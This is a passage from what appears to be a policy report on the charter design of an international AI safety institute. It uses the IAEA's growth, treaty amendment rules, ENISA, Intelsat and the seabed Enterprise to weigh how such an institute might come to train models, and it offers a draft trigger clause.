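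The Agency relied on the clause about deals between states, along with Article XII. Usually one country had sold another a reactor or fuel, and both then asked the Agency to carry out the inspections. States sometimes consented reluctantly. When the United States decided to replace its own inspectors with the Agency's, every partner except Japan objected strenuously at first, because they knew the Americans and feared that the Agency would send nationals of a hostile state, but they needed American fuel. A state could refuse a particular inspector, and it normally received at least a week's notice of a visit.

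All members paid for safeguards, because Article XIV counts them as an administrative expense, less any amount the Agency can recover from the states concerned. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million in 1970. By then the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

### Safeguards on whole countries

The next expansion depended on a clause that Thailand proposed. The 1956 draft allowed safeguards on a deal between states if the parties asked. Thailand's clause would also let a single state request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Fischer believes the United States had prompted the proposal. The more cynical delegations thought it naive because, in their view, no sensible government would inflict inspectors on itself, but the conference accepted it. A committee tidying up the text late at night decided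 not to bother with a rule on how to recover the cost.

Governments gained a reason to request safeguards fourteen years later, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in March 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Thailand's clause gave the Agency a legal basis for these inspections, as well as for inspecting civilian plants that the nuclear powers volunteered and material released from military stocks.

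The Board invited all members to help draft a standard agreement, and 48 took part. In March 1971 their committee produced an outline of 116 paragraphs, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Inspectors would follow nuclear material through a country's whole fuel cycle instead of watching individual plants. In exchange, states obtained tighter limits on access, with routine visits restricted to "strategic points" agreed in advance. The Board approved the outline as a basis for negotiation. The only dissent was a French reservation about money, which was later withdrawn. All members would continue to share the cost through the regular budget, with a new formula to limit what poorer countries paid.

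A state had to consent twice, first by ratifying the NPT and then by concluding an agreement with the Agency. This gave some states considerable bargaining power. Japan and five members of Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, refused to ratify the treaty until they knew the terms of inspection. The Europeans wanted Euratom to apply the safeguards while the IAEA made spot checks. The Agency rejected this, and after difficult negotiations the two bodies agreed that both would inspect, with Euratom providing more of the inspectors' time. The Agency's negotiators said they had agreed to the special terms for purely technical and organisational reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" and says the terms were needed to secure ratification, particularly by Germany and Japan.

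Although the Board could approve a model agreement in a day, it could not make states sign one. The European agreement, signed in 1973, did not take effect until 1977. Other states never signed one, and at the end of 1996, 63 parties to the NPT still had no safeguards agreement under the treaty. Nearly all of those that had missed the deadline were small developing countries without significant nuclear activities.

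### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. Some of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting regularly. They had gone there to check two reactors and their fuel, but the site had more than 80 other structures, which were closed to routine inspections because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. The Agency audited the accounts that states gave it, so it had little chance of finding anything a state left out.

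In 1993 IAEA officials started a review of safeguards, which they called Programme 93+2 because they hoped to finish in two years. They sorted the possible measures by whether the existing safeguards agreements already allowed them. The Board approved the measures that needed no new authority in June 1995. The others went into a separate agreement that states could add to their existing one.

This second group would let inspectors on a routine visit go beyond the strategic points and enter any building on a nuclear site. They could also visit factories that made parts for enrichment plants, even if no nuclear material was present. (Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reactors usually need a small increase, and bombs need a much larger one.) Several European governments objected that this was intrusive and that inspections of buildings without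 nuclear material might raise constitutional problems for them. A committee met 55 times to agree the text, and the Board approved it in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol.

Article III of the statute was broad enough for the Agency to carry out the new inspections, but the Board could not have introduced them just by interpreting the statute generously. Each state had agreed to particular limits on access, which the Agency could not change alone. The protocol therefore binds only the states that accept it. The Agency was under a rule of zero budget growth, so its officials hoped to pay for the extra work partly by inspecting ordinary power reactors less often.

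Even a right that states had already granted could be hard to use. The agreements based on INFCIRC/153 provide for "special inspections" outside the agreed points, and after the discoveries in Iraq the Board reaffirmed that these could take place anywhere in the country. In 1992 the Agency's analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. The Agency's Director General demanded a special inspection, and in February 1993 the Board backed him. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

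The Board then reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which only "invited" it to comply. In June 1994, after the Board suspended technical assistance, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Agency. It later agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States. But when Fischer finished his book in 1997, the inspectors had still not seen the two buildings, even though the statute, a signed agreement and a Board vote all supported the Agency's demand for access.

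### Safety and security

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 led governments to give the Agency a larger role in nuclear safety. The statute already allowed it to set safety standards, but a state had to apply them only to operations that involved the Agency, unless the state asked for them to apply more widely. Governments filled part of this gap with new treaties. In September 1986 they adopted one convention on early notification of accidents and another on emergency assistance. The first requires a state to report an accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and both give the Agency the task of passing on information or arranging help. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, states review one another's reports on their nuclear power plants.

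The states that join these conventions take on the duties, and the Agency mostly provides services to them. Those services fit easily within the statute's "any operation or service" useful for peaceful atomic energy, so the members did not need to amend it. Under the 1994 convention, the Agency's regular budget covers the basic cost of the convention's secretariat, so members outside the convention help to pay for it.

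Nuclear security, the protection of material and plants against theft and sabotage, has a weaker basis in the statute. Article IX mentions sabotage and "forcible seizure", but only for material in the Agency's possession. To advise a government on guarding its own reactors, the Agency has to rely on its general power to provide services, or perhaps on its power to set standards that protect life and property. It was doing such work long before the attacks of September 2001. Fischer records revisions to its recommendations on physical protection in 1989 and 1993. The 1989 revision aimed to treat sabotage as seriously as theft. After 2001 the Agency greatly expanded this help, paying for much of it with voluntary contributions. Its advisers visit countries that invite them.

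The Agency's role in military matters expanded in a similar way. Fischer regards military nuclear activities as outside its statutory scope, yet by the 1990s its members accepted that it could deal with some of what the arms race had left behind. For instance, it assessed the risks from nuclear waste that warships had dumped in the Arctic and the safety of former test sites in Central Asia and the Pacific. Members did not amend the statute to allow this work, and the governments that had once objected no longer did.

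### The fuel bank

In all these cases the Agency checked, advised or set rules. Its reserve of reactor fuel is different because the Agency owns the material, which makes the reserve the closest parallel to an AI institute that acquires computers and trains a model.

The drafters had planned from the beginning for the Agency to hold nuclear material, and Article IX requires it to establish storage facilities "as soon as practicable". At the end of the 1956 conference, the United States offered material containing 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, and promised to match what other countries gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union had already pledged 50 kilograms. Despite this power, this duty and these offers, the Agency did not open a store until 2019.

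Fischer's account suggests several reasons why the Agency rarely acted as a supplier. The plan to shrink the two superpowers' stockpiles depended on their cooperation, which the Cold War had made impracticable by 1958. Members of the US Congress preferred that the United States supply other countries directly, so that it could choose who received American material and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. Buyers also had little reason to go through the Agency, because a contract with the manufacturer was generally simpler and no more expensive. The few power reactors that the Agency did "supply", to Mexico and Yugoslavia, went straight from the manufacturer to the customer. The Agency's part was a formality for governments that wanted to keep some distance on paper from the real supplier.

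In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, revived the idea for a new purpose when it proposed an international bank of low-enriched uranium. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* explains that countries that want nuclear power may worry that a supplier will cut them off. This gives them a reason to build their own enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. A guaranteed reserve would reduce the need for such plants. Eisenhower's store was supposed to take material away from countries that had the bomb, but NTI wanted to discourage other countries from getting the means to make one. The same article of the statute could serve both plans because it regulates how the Agency holds material without specifying the purpose.

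The Board authorised the bank in December 2010. Setting it up took nine more years because the Agency had to arrange a host, a purpose-built store, suppliers and transport. Cornel Feruta, the Agency's acting head, said in a statement carried by InDepthNews that the Agency had never undertaken a project of such "legal, operational and logistical complexity". The first shipment, from the French company Orano, reached a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, in October 2019. The second arrived in December and, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet, consisted of Kazakh uranium enriched in Russia.

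The bank now holds 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three partial refuellings. The bank is a supplier of last resort, so it could succeed without anyone ever drawing on it.

The fuel bank's funding is also unusual. According to the IAEA, voluntary contributions of $150 million cover the whole cost, including about 20 years of operation. The donors include NTI, the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan, which also contributed by hosting the store. The bank therefore did not need money from the regular budget, the amount of which requires a two-thirds majority. A member that opposed the plan could vote against it on the Board but could not block its funding.

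The uranium bank does not fit the statute perfectly. Article IX assumes that members will offer material from their own stocks, but the Agency obtained much of this uranium from a company. The broader power in Article III to make provision for materials probably covers that. Article IX also requires the Agency to spread its stores geographically so that no country or region holds a large amount. A single site in Kazakhstan is easy to justify while it holds one reactor load, but a bank many times larger might need a second site.

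### What the statute did and did not make easier

The pattern is clearer with the cases side by side.

| New work | Basis in the statute | Who decided | Who else had to consent | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on single plants | Safeguards at the request of the parties to a deal | The Board | Supplier and recipient | All members |
| Safeguards on whole countries | Safeguards at the request of a state | States in the NPT, then the Board | Each inspected state | All members, with relief for poorer ones |
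| Additional Protocol | The same | The Board | Each state that accepts it | All members, under a budget freeze |
| Safety conventions | Services and safety standards | States, by treaty | Each state that joins | Largely all members |
| Nuclear security | Services, possibly safety standards | The Agency's governing bodies | Each state that asks for help | Largely donors |
| Fuel bank | Materials, storage and facilities | The Board | Kazakhstan and the suppliers | Donors |

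The members did not have to amend the statute in any of these cases. This saved a lot of time, because two-thirds of the members must accept an amendment, usually through their parliaments. It also meant that a minority could not block new work. India and the Soviet Union opposed the first safeguards rules but could not stop them, as they could have under a rule of unanimity.

The Agency still needed a country's agreement before it could enter. Because the statute was broad, the hard negotiations took place over hundreds of separate agreements instead of the charter, and each state could bargain over its own terms. This was arguably a weakness, because it allowed North Korea to delay its agreement until nearly five years after it was due. It is probably also why so many states accepted a charter with such wide powers, since they knew the Agency could not use those powers on their territory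 without a further signature.

Events mattered as much as the statute's wording. Fischer notes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the Agency at a distance when things were going well and gave it more to do after something went wrong, as with Chernobyl and Iraq. The broad mandate let governments act quickly once they wanted to, but it did little to motivate them. For example, the Agency went more than half a century without a fuel store, even though the statute allowed one.

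### How far the comparison with AI holds

States could found an AI institute by treaty and copy Article III, replacing "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence". The institute could then perform any operation or service useful in AI research, development or practical application for peaceful purposes. That would cover all five levels of activity, including developing a frontier model for public use. The institute could also acquire its own computing centre if it considered cloud companies' terms unsatisfactory. A simple majority of its board could start the work without amending the charter.

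The IAEA is a limited precedent for an AI safety institute because it did not begin as a safety body. Its founders gave it the job of promoting nuclear technology, and its original functions included "development". Its best-known growth was towards inspection rather than development. It is therefore good evidence that a broad charter can accommodate new functions, but poor evidence that a body founded only to test a technology can later start making it. If an AI institute's charter said only that it should "promote the safety of advanced AI", its lawyers would have to argue for development from that purpose alone.

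The need for state consent slowed the IAEA's inspections, but it would do very little to slow an institute's move into AI development. A state can keep inspectors out by refusing to sign. Training a model does not require entering another country's territory, so a member that objects can withhold only its vote and its money. Apart from its board's approval, the institute would mainly need the consent of the country hosting its computers and of its chip suppliers. The IAEA's fuel bank is therefore a much better guide to how such a move would go than its safeguards are.

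Founders who want to control whether an AI safety institute moves into development should consider how it will be funded. Donors paid for the whole IAEA fuel bank, and they could just as easily pay for small experimental models at an AI institute, whatever the other members thought. The International Center for Future Generations estimates that a near-frontier laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, more than two hundred times the cost of the fuel bank, so it would probably need money from governments' regular budgets. Even then, a few rich members might pay for it without the rest. If the founders want every member to have a say, the charter could require a special majority before the institute accepts money for a training run above a certain size. The IAEA's statute partly does this by requiring the General Conference, which includes all the members, to approve the rules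 for accepting voluntary contributions.

Uranium is also easier to control after it is supplied than model weights are after release. The fuel bank's stock is a fixed 90 tonnes. If a country misuses nuclear material that the Agency has supplied, Article XII allows the Agency to demand it back, and inspectors can at least weigh what remains. An institute that releases a model's weights cannot recall them, because the recipient may have made any number of copies. The IAEA's founders could leave the decision to supply material to a later board partly because they had attached conditions that would still apply after the material was supplied. A board that releases a model's weights has no comparable way to enforce its conditions, which is a reason to make release harder to approve than training.

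The founders did anticipate one problem that an AI institute would share. American officials preparing for the 1956 conference recognised that promoting nuclear technology conflicted with controlling it, since the spread of reactors would make it easier for more countries to build weapons. They went ahead because they thought that other suppliers, less worried about weapons, would fill the gap if the United States withdrew. Article XII of the statute requires the Agency's inspectors to check its own operations too, both for safety and for any military use. An AI institute's charter could similarly require its testers to examine every model the institute trains. However, the Agency's inspectors report to the Director General, who also runs the operations they inspect. An AI institute that copied this arrangement would still be testing its own models, so its charter would also need to give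 outside testers access to them.

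## Amendment rules, expiry dates and trigger clauses

The IAEA's members expanded its work under a broad statute. If an AI institute's charter instead had a closed list of permitted activities, or banned training, its member states could expand its work only by amending the charter, replacing it with a new treaty (as the members of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation did in 1960), or using a shortcut that the founders had included.

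### The stages of an amendment

Article XVIII of the IAEA's statute, which the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, takes an amendment through four stages:

1. Any member may propose an amendment. The Director General sends the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it.
2. The Board of Governors comments on the proposal. The Conference then approves it if two-thirds of the members present and voting are in favour.
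3. Each government obtains whatever approval its own constitution requires, and deposits a document of acceptance with the United States, which keeps the record.
4. Once two-thirds of all members have accepted, the amendment takes effect for every member, including those that voted against it and those that never replied.

A member unwilling to accept an amendment may leave the Agency by written notice. It still owes that year's contribution and must honour its contracts for Agency projects.

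Acceptance by two-thirds of all members is much harder to reach than a two-thirds vote in the Conference. In an organisation of 180 members, roughly the IAEA's present size, the Conference can meet with 91 of them and approve an amendment with 61 votes, but the amendment then needs 120 acceptances. A government with no strong opinion can stay away from the vote without affecting the result, but failing to respond at the acceptance stage has the same effect as refusing.

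The right to withdraw would do little to protect a state that thought an AI institute was about to train a dangerous model. A state that left would lose its vote and its access to information about the project, and the model would be no less dangerous to it. Withdrawal matters more as a threat from a member that others cannot easily replace, such as the one that hosts the computers or pays the largest share.

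The IAEA's three successful amendments took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces them through the Agency's archives. The first took effect a little over a year after the Conference approved it, the second in under three years, and the third, which dealt with a seat for China, in about five.

Members applied part of the first amendment before it took effect. The amendment added two elected seats to the Board, so that Latin America would have three and Africa and the Middle East would share three. While governments were still accepting it, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend as observers with every right of a Board member except the vote. A few governments called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it. The council of an AI institute might similarly approve a "pilot" training run while an amendment was pending, so that the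 model would already exist when the amendment took effect or failed.

### Why two amendments from 1999 are still waiting

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved two amendments. One would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. The other would let the Agency adopt its budget every two years instead of every year.

The first had taken 22 years to negotiate. In 1977 Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the seats on the Board, and African and Asian governments asked for more. The United States, Britain and Canada doubted that a larger Board was needed or would work well. Year after year, the Conference asked for further consultations. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for sharing out the seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. The group's only concrete result was a decision to open two committees to countries outside the Board, which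 the Board could do on its own authority.

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reports that 68 members had accepted the amendment on the Board's size by June 2025, out of the 120 needed. The Dutch government's treaty database, in *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70. For the budget amendment, the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) reports 62 acceptances, with none since the previous report. The Dutch database lists the same 62 in *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*.

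Governments were fairly quick to accept the larger Board at first. The IAEA's list shows 41 acceptances by the end of 2004, but only 29 more in the two decades since. The number required has risen as new members have joined, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. As a result, the amendment was slightly further from taking effect in June 2025, when it was 52 acceptances short, than in August 2007, when it was 49 short.

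Drafters can avoid this by setting the required number of acceptances on the day the members adopt an amendment. That alone would not have enlarged the Board, since 70 acceptances would not have met even the 2007 target.

A long dispute about Israel complicates the Board amendment but probably doesn't explain why so few states have accepted it, since the budget amendment involves no such dispute and has fewer acceptances. The more likely reason is that accepting an amendment takes up some parliamentary time and brings a government very little. The IAEA functions with 35 Board members and an annual budget, although it complains that preparing a budget every year takes up staff time it could use elsewhere. States with advanced nuclear industries have even less reason to hurry, because the outgoing Board repeatedly designates them for seats. In 2019 the United States defended the 1999 resolution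 as the appropriate way to change the Board, but it has not accepted the amendment. Russia, China and India have not accepted it either, although Britain, France, Germany and Japan have.

The dispute about Israel would matter if the amendment received the acceptances it needs. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) sets a further condition in a new paragraph K. Before the Board can be enlarged, the Board and the Conference must each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to one of eight geographical areas. If all 35 Board members vote, four opponents can block the list.

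The Conference could approve the amendment in 1999 because this condition postponed the argument over the list. Arab governments had said in 1998 that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a peace settlement. Slovenia then proposed raising the majority required for the list from two-thirds to 90 per cent and requiring consensus within an area before any later change that affected it.

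More than 26 years later there is still no approved list. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed. Some told him that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several. Twelve members still belong to no area and so cannot stand for election to the Board, but most of them have not accepted the amendment that would help them. Kazakhstan, which had tried for three decades to join a group, eventually found a quicker route than waiting for the list. In 2025 it announced that it would compete with the Philippines for a seat, and the Far East group agreed to admit it.

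An amendment allowing an AI institute to train models could end up in the same position. If the members agreed on the principle but made the amendment conditional on an approved list of permitted projects, or of countries whose nationals could see the weights, a small group could keep it from ever taking effect without openly opposing it.

### A worked example with twelve members

Suppose twelve states found an institute and later propose an amendment that would let it train large models. Each state will accept with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. If the charter requires unanimity, the chance of success is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. If it requires eight of the twelve, the amendment succeeds as long as no more than four refuse:

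P = Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

Here k is the number of refusals and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k states refuse. The sum is about 0.996. An amendment is therefore almost certain to pass under a two-thirds rule but likely to fail under unanimity, even though every state is strongly inclined to accept it. Each state would have to accept with a probability of about 0.944 for the amendment to have a fifty per cent chance under unanimity.

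Real governments do not decide independently. Suppose five of the twelve are allies that always act together, and the group accepts with probability 0.9. The chance of unanimity rises to 0.9⁸, or 0.43, because there are effectively eight decisions instead of twelve. The chance of at least eight acceptances falls to 0.90, because the other seven states cannot reach eight without the allies.

| Assumption | All twelve accept | At least eight accept |
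|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently, probability 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.996 |
| One is certain to refuse, the rest as above | 0 | 0.98 |
| Five act as a bloc, the rest as above | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| All twelve act together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each decides independently, probability 0.39 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |

A single opposing government can block an amendment under unanimity but has little effect under the two-thirds rule. Even a government that cares little about AI can use its veto to demand something else in exchange for its acceptance, such as a lower contribution or the site of the next computing centre.

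The last row uses the proportion of IAEA members that have accepted the larger Board since 1999. As that case illustrates, the voting rule may matter less than whether governments respond at all. CERN's members all accepted their 1971 revision in just over three years, so nearly all of them almost certainly wanted the new laboratory.

### Deciding in advance what will be easy to change

Founders can also entrench a clause, which makes it harder to amend than the rest of the charter. For example, the founders of an AI institute could let two-thirds of the members amend most of the charter but require all of them to approve any change to a ban on releasing models.

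A charter that entrenches a ban also needs to entrench its amendment article. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members can first delete the requirement of unanimity and then delete the ban by an ordinary amendment. Founders should not entrench details that can go out of date, such as a fixed FLOP limit, because they would be nearly impossible to correct.

Numbers and technical definitions fit better in an annex that the governing board can change. Similarly, the IAEA's statute defines "special fissionable materials" as a list of materials plus any others that the Board "shall from time to time determine". The Board can bring a new material within the Agency's rules by a simple majority, without any parliament's approval, but it cannot use this power to give the Agency a new function.

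Another method is to treat silence as consent. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), governments can amend most of the technical rules for ships by tacit acceptance. An amendment takes effect after a set period unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object. Under such a rule, the IAEA's change to a two-year budget would probably have taken effect long ago.

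Both methods suit an AI institute's compute limits and security standards. They are riskier for a list of permitted activities, because a council that can easily add "training frontier models" to an annex has an open mandate in practice. One solution is to let the council remove activities from the list or adjust their details, but require a full amendment to add one.

Review conferences bring the members together at a set time to reconsider the whole charter. The IAEA's statute put the question of a general review on the agenda of the fifth annual Conference after it took effect, and allowed a simple majority to call one then or later. A review cannot itself change the charter, because any resulting amendment has to go through the usual stages. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) went further in its rules for seabed mining, which provided for a review fifteen years after commercial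 mining began. If the states had not agreed on the system after five more years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments, which would bind everyone once three-quarters had ratified. The United States objected that this could impose changes on it without its consent, and a 1994 agreement removed the provision before any mining had taken place.

### Expiry dates: ENISA

If its members do nothing, a body normally continues as it is, but one whose mandate has an expiry date closes on that date.

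The EU founded ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, by a regulation in 2004 and gave it a five-year term, largely to advise and share expertise. In 2008 and 2011 the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers extended its term without changing its tasks, while they discussed its future. A new regulation in 2013 gave it seven more years and somewhat wider tasks. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 made ENISA permanent and gave it the job of preparing EU-wide schemes for certifying the security of digital products and services. The Commission now has to evaluate the agency every five years, and may propose changing its mandate if it is no longer justified.

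ENISA grew despite its repeated deadlines. Legislators had to revisit its mandate each time, which gave supporters of a larger agency a chance to ask for more. An agency with staff, a headquarters and a host government usually has someone to defend it when its mandate is about to expire. Opponents of expansion also have leverage, because they can offer a short extension in return for leaving the agency's tasks unchanged, as happened twice with ENISA.

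ENISA's mandate was also easier to change than a treaty body's would be, because national parliaments don't have to ratify an EU regulation. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, now 55 per cent of the member states representing 65 per cent of the population. The EU also amended a regulation in 2024 to add AI to the work of EuroHPC, its supercomputing body. If an AI institute's treaty expired every five years and every parliament had to renew it, a delay in one country could close the institute by accident.

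A charter can more precisely put the expiry date on one power instead of the whole institute. For example, it might let the institute train large models for five years, then return it to testing only unless the council renewed the power. The testers would keep their jobs either way, so a council member could vote against renewal without threatening the institute's ordinary work.

### Interim agreements: Intelsat

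Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, began in August 1964 under interim agreements that its members intended to replace. The United States had a clear lead in satellites and wanted to start quickly. European governments did not want to make American dominance permanent before they had developed their own industries. The interim agreements gave the American company Comsat an initial share of about 61 per cent of the investment and votes, and made it the manager of the system.

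In exchange, the members promised to renegotiate. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government then had to call a conference within three months. The target date for the new terms to take effect was 1 January 1970. Governments began negotiating in Washington in February 1969, but the permanent agreements opened for signature only in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. The agreements limited any one member's vote on the board to 40 per cent and created an assembly of all the member governments.

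The interim agreement was to remain in force until the new arrangements replaced it. That kept the satellites running during a three-year overrun, but it also meant delay favoured whoever benefited from the old terms. Other governments still won a substantial concession, probably because a global telephone and television network needed ground stations in their countries.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests copying this approach for a US-led multilateral project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Interim terms would let a few countries begin before settling every question about votes and profits, and would give hesitant partners a promise of better terms later.

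Intelsat is only partial evidence for a safety institute because it was set up to operate satellites from the start. Its members renegotiated who controlled the work, not whether the organisation should do it. An AI institute's partners might also lose bargaining power between the interim and final agreements. Satellites were of little commercial use without foreign ground stations, but a country that holds the chips and the weights could run an AI model without its partners. If the partners accept interim terms, they should probably secure copies of the weights, or some control over the computers, before training starts.

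An AI institute could use the same method to set its functions. Its founders might agree that it will test models for five years and that a conference in the fourth year will decide whether it should build them. They would need to specify what happens if the conference ends without agreement, because the side that prefers that outcome can get it by prolonging the talks. Opponents of development would benefit if the institute continues testing, and supporters would benefit if it gains the power to train models unless the members agree otherwise.

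### Trigger clauses: the Enterprise

A trigger clause activates a function when a stated condition is met. The best-known trigger clause that has not worked as its first supporters hoped concerns deep-seabed mining.

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set up the International Seabed Authority to manage minerals beyond national waters. It gave the Authority a mining arm, the Enterprise, which would compete with states and companies. Anyone who wanted to explore a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. States would finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees. Companies could be required to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms.

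The United States voted against the convention, and most other industrialised countries stayed out because of the seabed provisions. To bring them in, governments negotiated the 1994 agreement on implementing those provisions. It kept the Enterprise but removed the duty to finance it and the compulsory sale of technology. It also left the Enterprise's functions with the Authority's secretariat until either the Authority approves somebody else's plan for commercial mining or its Council receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Council must then consider whether the Enterprise should operate independently, and must allow this if joint ventures with it would be commercially sound.

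Neither event has produced an independent Enterprise. By the end of 2025 the Authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts but had approved no plan for commercial mining, because its members had not finished the rules for it. In 2012 the mining company Nautilus Minerals proposed a joint venture, but the Council thought it was too early to make the Enterprise independent. The Enterprise had a claim to reserved sites but no money, equipment or independent staff to negotiate a deal, and it could not get such a staff until a deal was in prospect.

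The Council's voting rules add another obstacle. The Council has 36 members, and if they cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting. A majority in any of four groups of members can also block it. Three of these groups have only four members each, including one for the largest consumers of the minerals and one for the largest investors in seabed mining. Three countries in one such group could therefore prevent the Enterprise from becoming independent, even if everyone else agreed that the condition was satisfied.

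Another trigger in the 1994 agreement was easy to invoke but had little effect. A state whose company intends to apply for commercial mining can require the Council to finish the necessary rules within two years. Nauru did this in 2021 on behalf of a company it sponsored. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023, and no mining followed. After a missed deadline, the agreement requires only that the Council consider an application without the finished rules, and states disagreed about what that meant. In 2025 the company's parent group applied to the United States for permission instead. US approval would not count as approval by the Authority, so commercial mining could begin without activating the Enterprise.

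The Enterprise stayed inactive largely because the states with the money and technology had made its start depend on events they could influence. This was the result that governments opposed to a public mining company wanted. Supporters of an AI institute with a dormant power to train models should expect similar treatment. Even after the condition is met, the institute will be unable to train models unless its charter provides the money, staff and chips to do so.

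### A draft trigger clause for an AI institute

Here is a clause for an institute with twelve member states that normally tests models and trains only small ones:

1. The Institute shall not train a model using more computation than Annex A allows, except under this article.
2. The Council may authorise a larger training run for safety research if an independent panel of five scientists finds that (a) the developers of at least three of the ten most capable AI models have refused the Institute adequate access for 180 consecutive days, and (b) the Institute cannot do the research on any model available to it.
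3. An authorisation requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. It shall name the project and its maximum computation, and shall expire after three years.
4. The Institute shall not release a model trained under this article, or its weights.
5. The Council may raise the limit in Annex A only by the majority in paragraph 3. Paragraphs 4 and 5 may be changed only if every member accepts.

Without paragraph 5, a council that could not satisfy the trigger would raise the ordinary limit in the annex instead. The clause also gives the council a choice ("may authorise") because an automatic trigger would leave the decision to whoever controlled the triggering facts.

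Developers control some of the facts that activate a trigger clause. If the trigger is 180 consecutive days of refused access, a developer could refuse for 179 days, grant access for one day and then refuse again. Counting the total days of refusal over a year would be harder to evade. A developer could also offer access too restricted to be useful, which is why the panel has to judge whether access is "adequate". That gives the panel a good deal of power, so an annex should list the minimum access required, such as a number of queries, the right to test without safeguards and a period of access before release.

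A government that hosted most of the leading developers could manipulate the same condition by keeping any interruption too short to activate the trigger, or by prolonging one if it wanted the institute to start training. AISI's 17 days without new American models would have fallen far short of the threshold. Because the ten most capable models may come from only two or three countries, the number of refusals is a poor measure of how many governments are behind them.

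The institute's own staff may also have an interest in the result. Researchers who want to train a large model could make demands no company would accept and then report the refusals. They would also be the obvious people to rank the ten most capable models, so the charter should have the panel do the ranking instead and let developers submit evidence.

Whoever appoints the panel could block the clause by leaving seats empty, without voting on a training run. The World Trade Organization's appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had refused to agree to new judges. To avoid this, the charter could let an outside official, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, fill any seat that the members leave vacant for 60 days.

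If the panel finds that the condition is met, five of the twelve council members can still block authorisation by voting against it or abstaining, because the clause counts all members, not just those voting. The founders may want this. The country that hosts the computers could also refuse an electricity connection, and the country that makes the chips could refuse an export licence. The clause cannot prevent either refusal, but the founders could obtain promises from both countries in advance through separate agreements.

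The draft stops the institute from training after three years but does not cover the model it has already trained. This is a serious gap, because the institute could finish training on the last permitted day, then keep and use a near-frontier model indefinitely. The authorisation should specify in advance whether the institute must delete the weights or may keep them for listed experiments, and who will check that it complies.

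## From the OEEC to the OECD: joint projects, then a new convention

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) became a sponsor of nuclear plants without amending its charter. Sixteen governments and the military commanders of the western zones of Germany had founded it in April 1948 to run the European side of the Marshall Plan. Under the plan, the United States provided about $13 billion for recovery after the Second World War. The OEEC was a coordinating body in which members divided the aid, compared economic plans and negotiated lower trade barriers. *After Life* (Patel, 2025) explains that the OEEC had completed its original mission by 1952. By then it had started to take on other work.

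In 1960 its members negotiated a new charter, which turned the OEEC into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The organisation thus grew first by adding projects under its old charter and then by replacing that charter.

### The room in the 1948 convention

The OEEC's founding treaty, the *Convention for European Economic Co-operation* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948), tied the organisation to the Marshall Plan less closely than its history suggests. Article 11 gives the OEEC's aim as "the achievement of a sound European economy" and describes the recovery programme as only an immediate task. Article 12 lists four functions, two of which name the recovery programme, and allows the OEEC to assume "such other functions as may be agreed".

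That last clause is broader than the WHO's catch-all, which is tied to the WHO's objective. Under Article 12, the members could give the OEEC a new function by agreeing on it. The voting rule protected a reluctant government, because Article 14 required all the members to agree to a decision. A member could instead declare that the subject did not interest it and abstain, and the decision then bound the others.

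Under Article 15, the Council, on which every member sat, could set up "technical committees or other bodies" to carry out the OEEC's functions. Under Article 19, each body consisted of the members most concerned with its subject. A group of governments could therefore work on something within the OEEC without the rest taking part.

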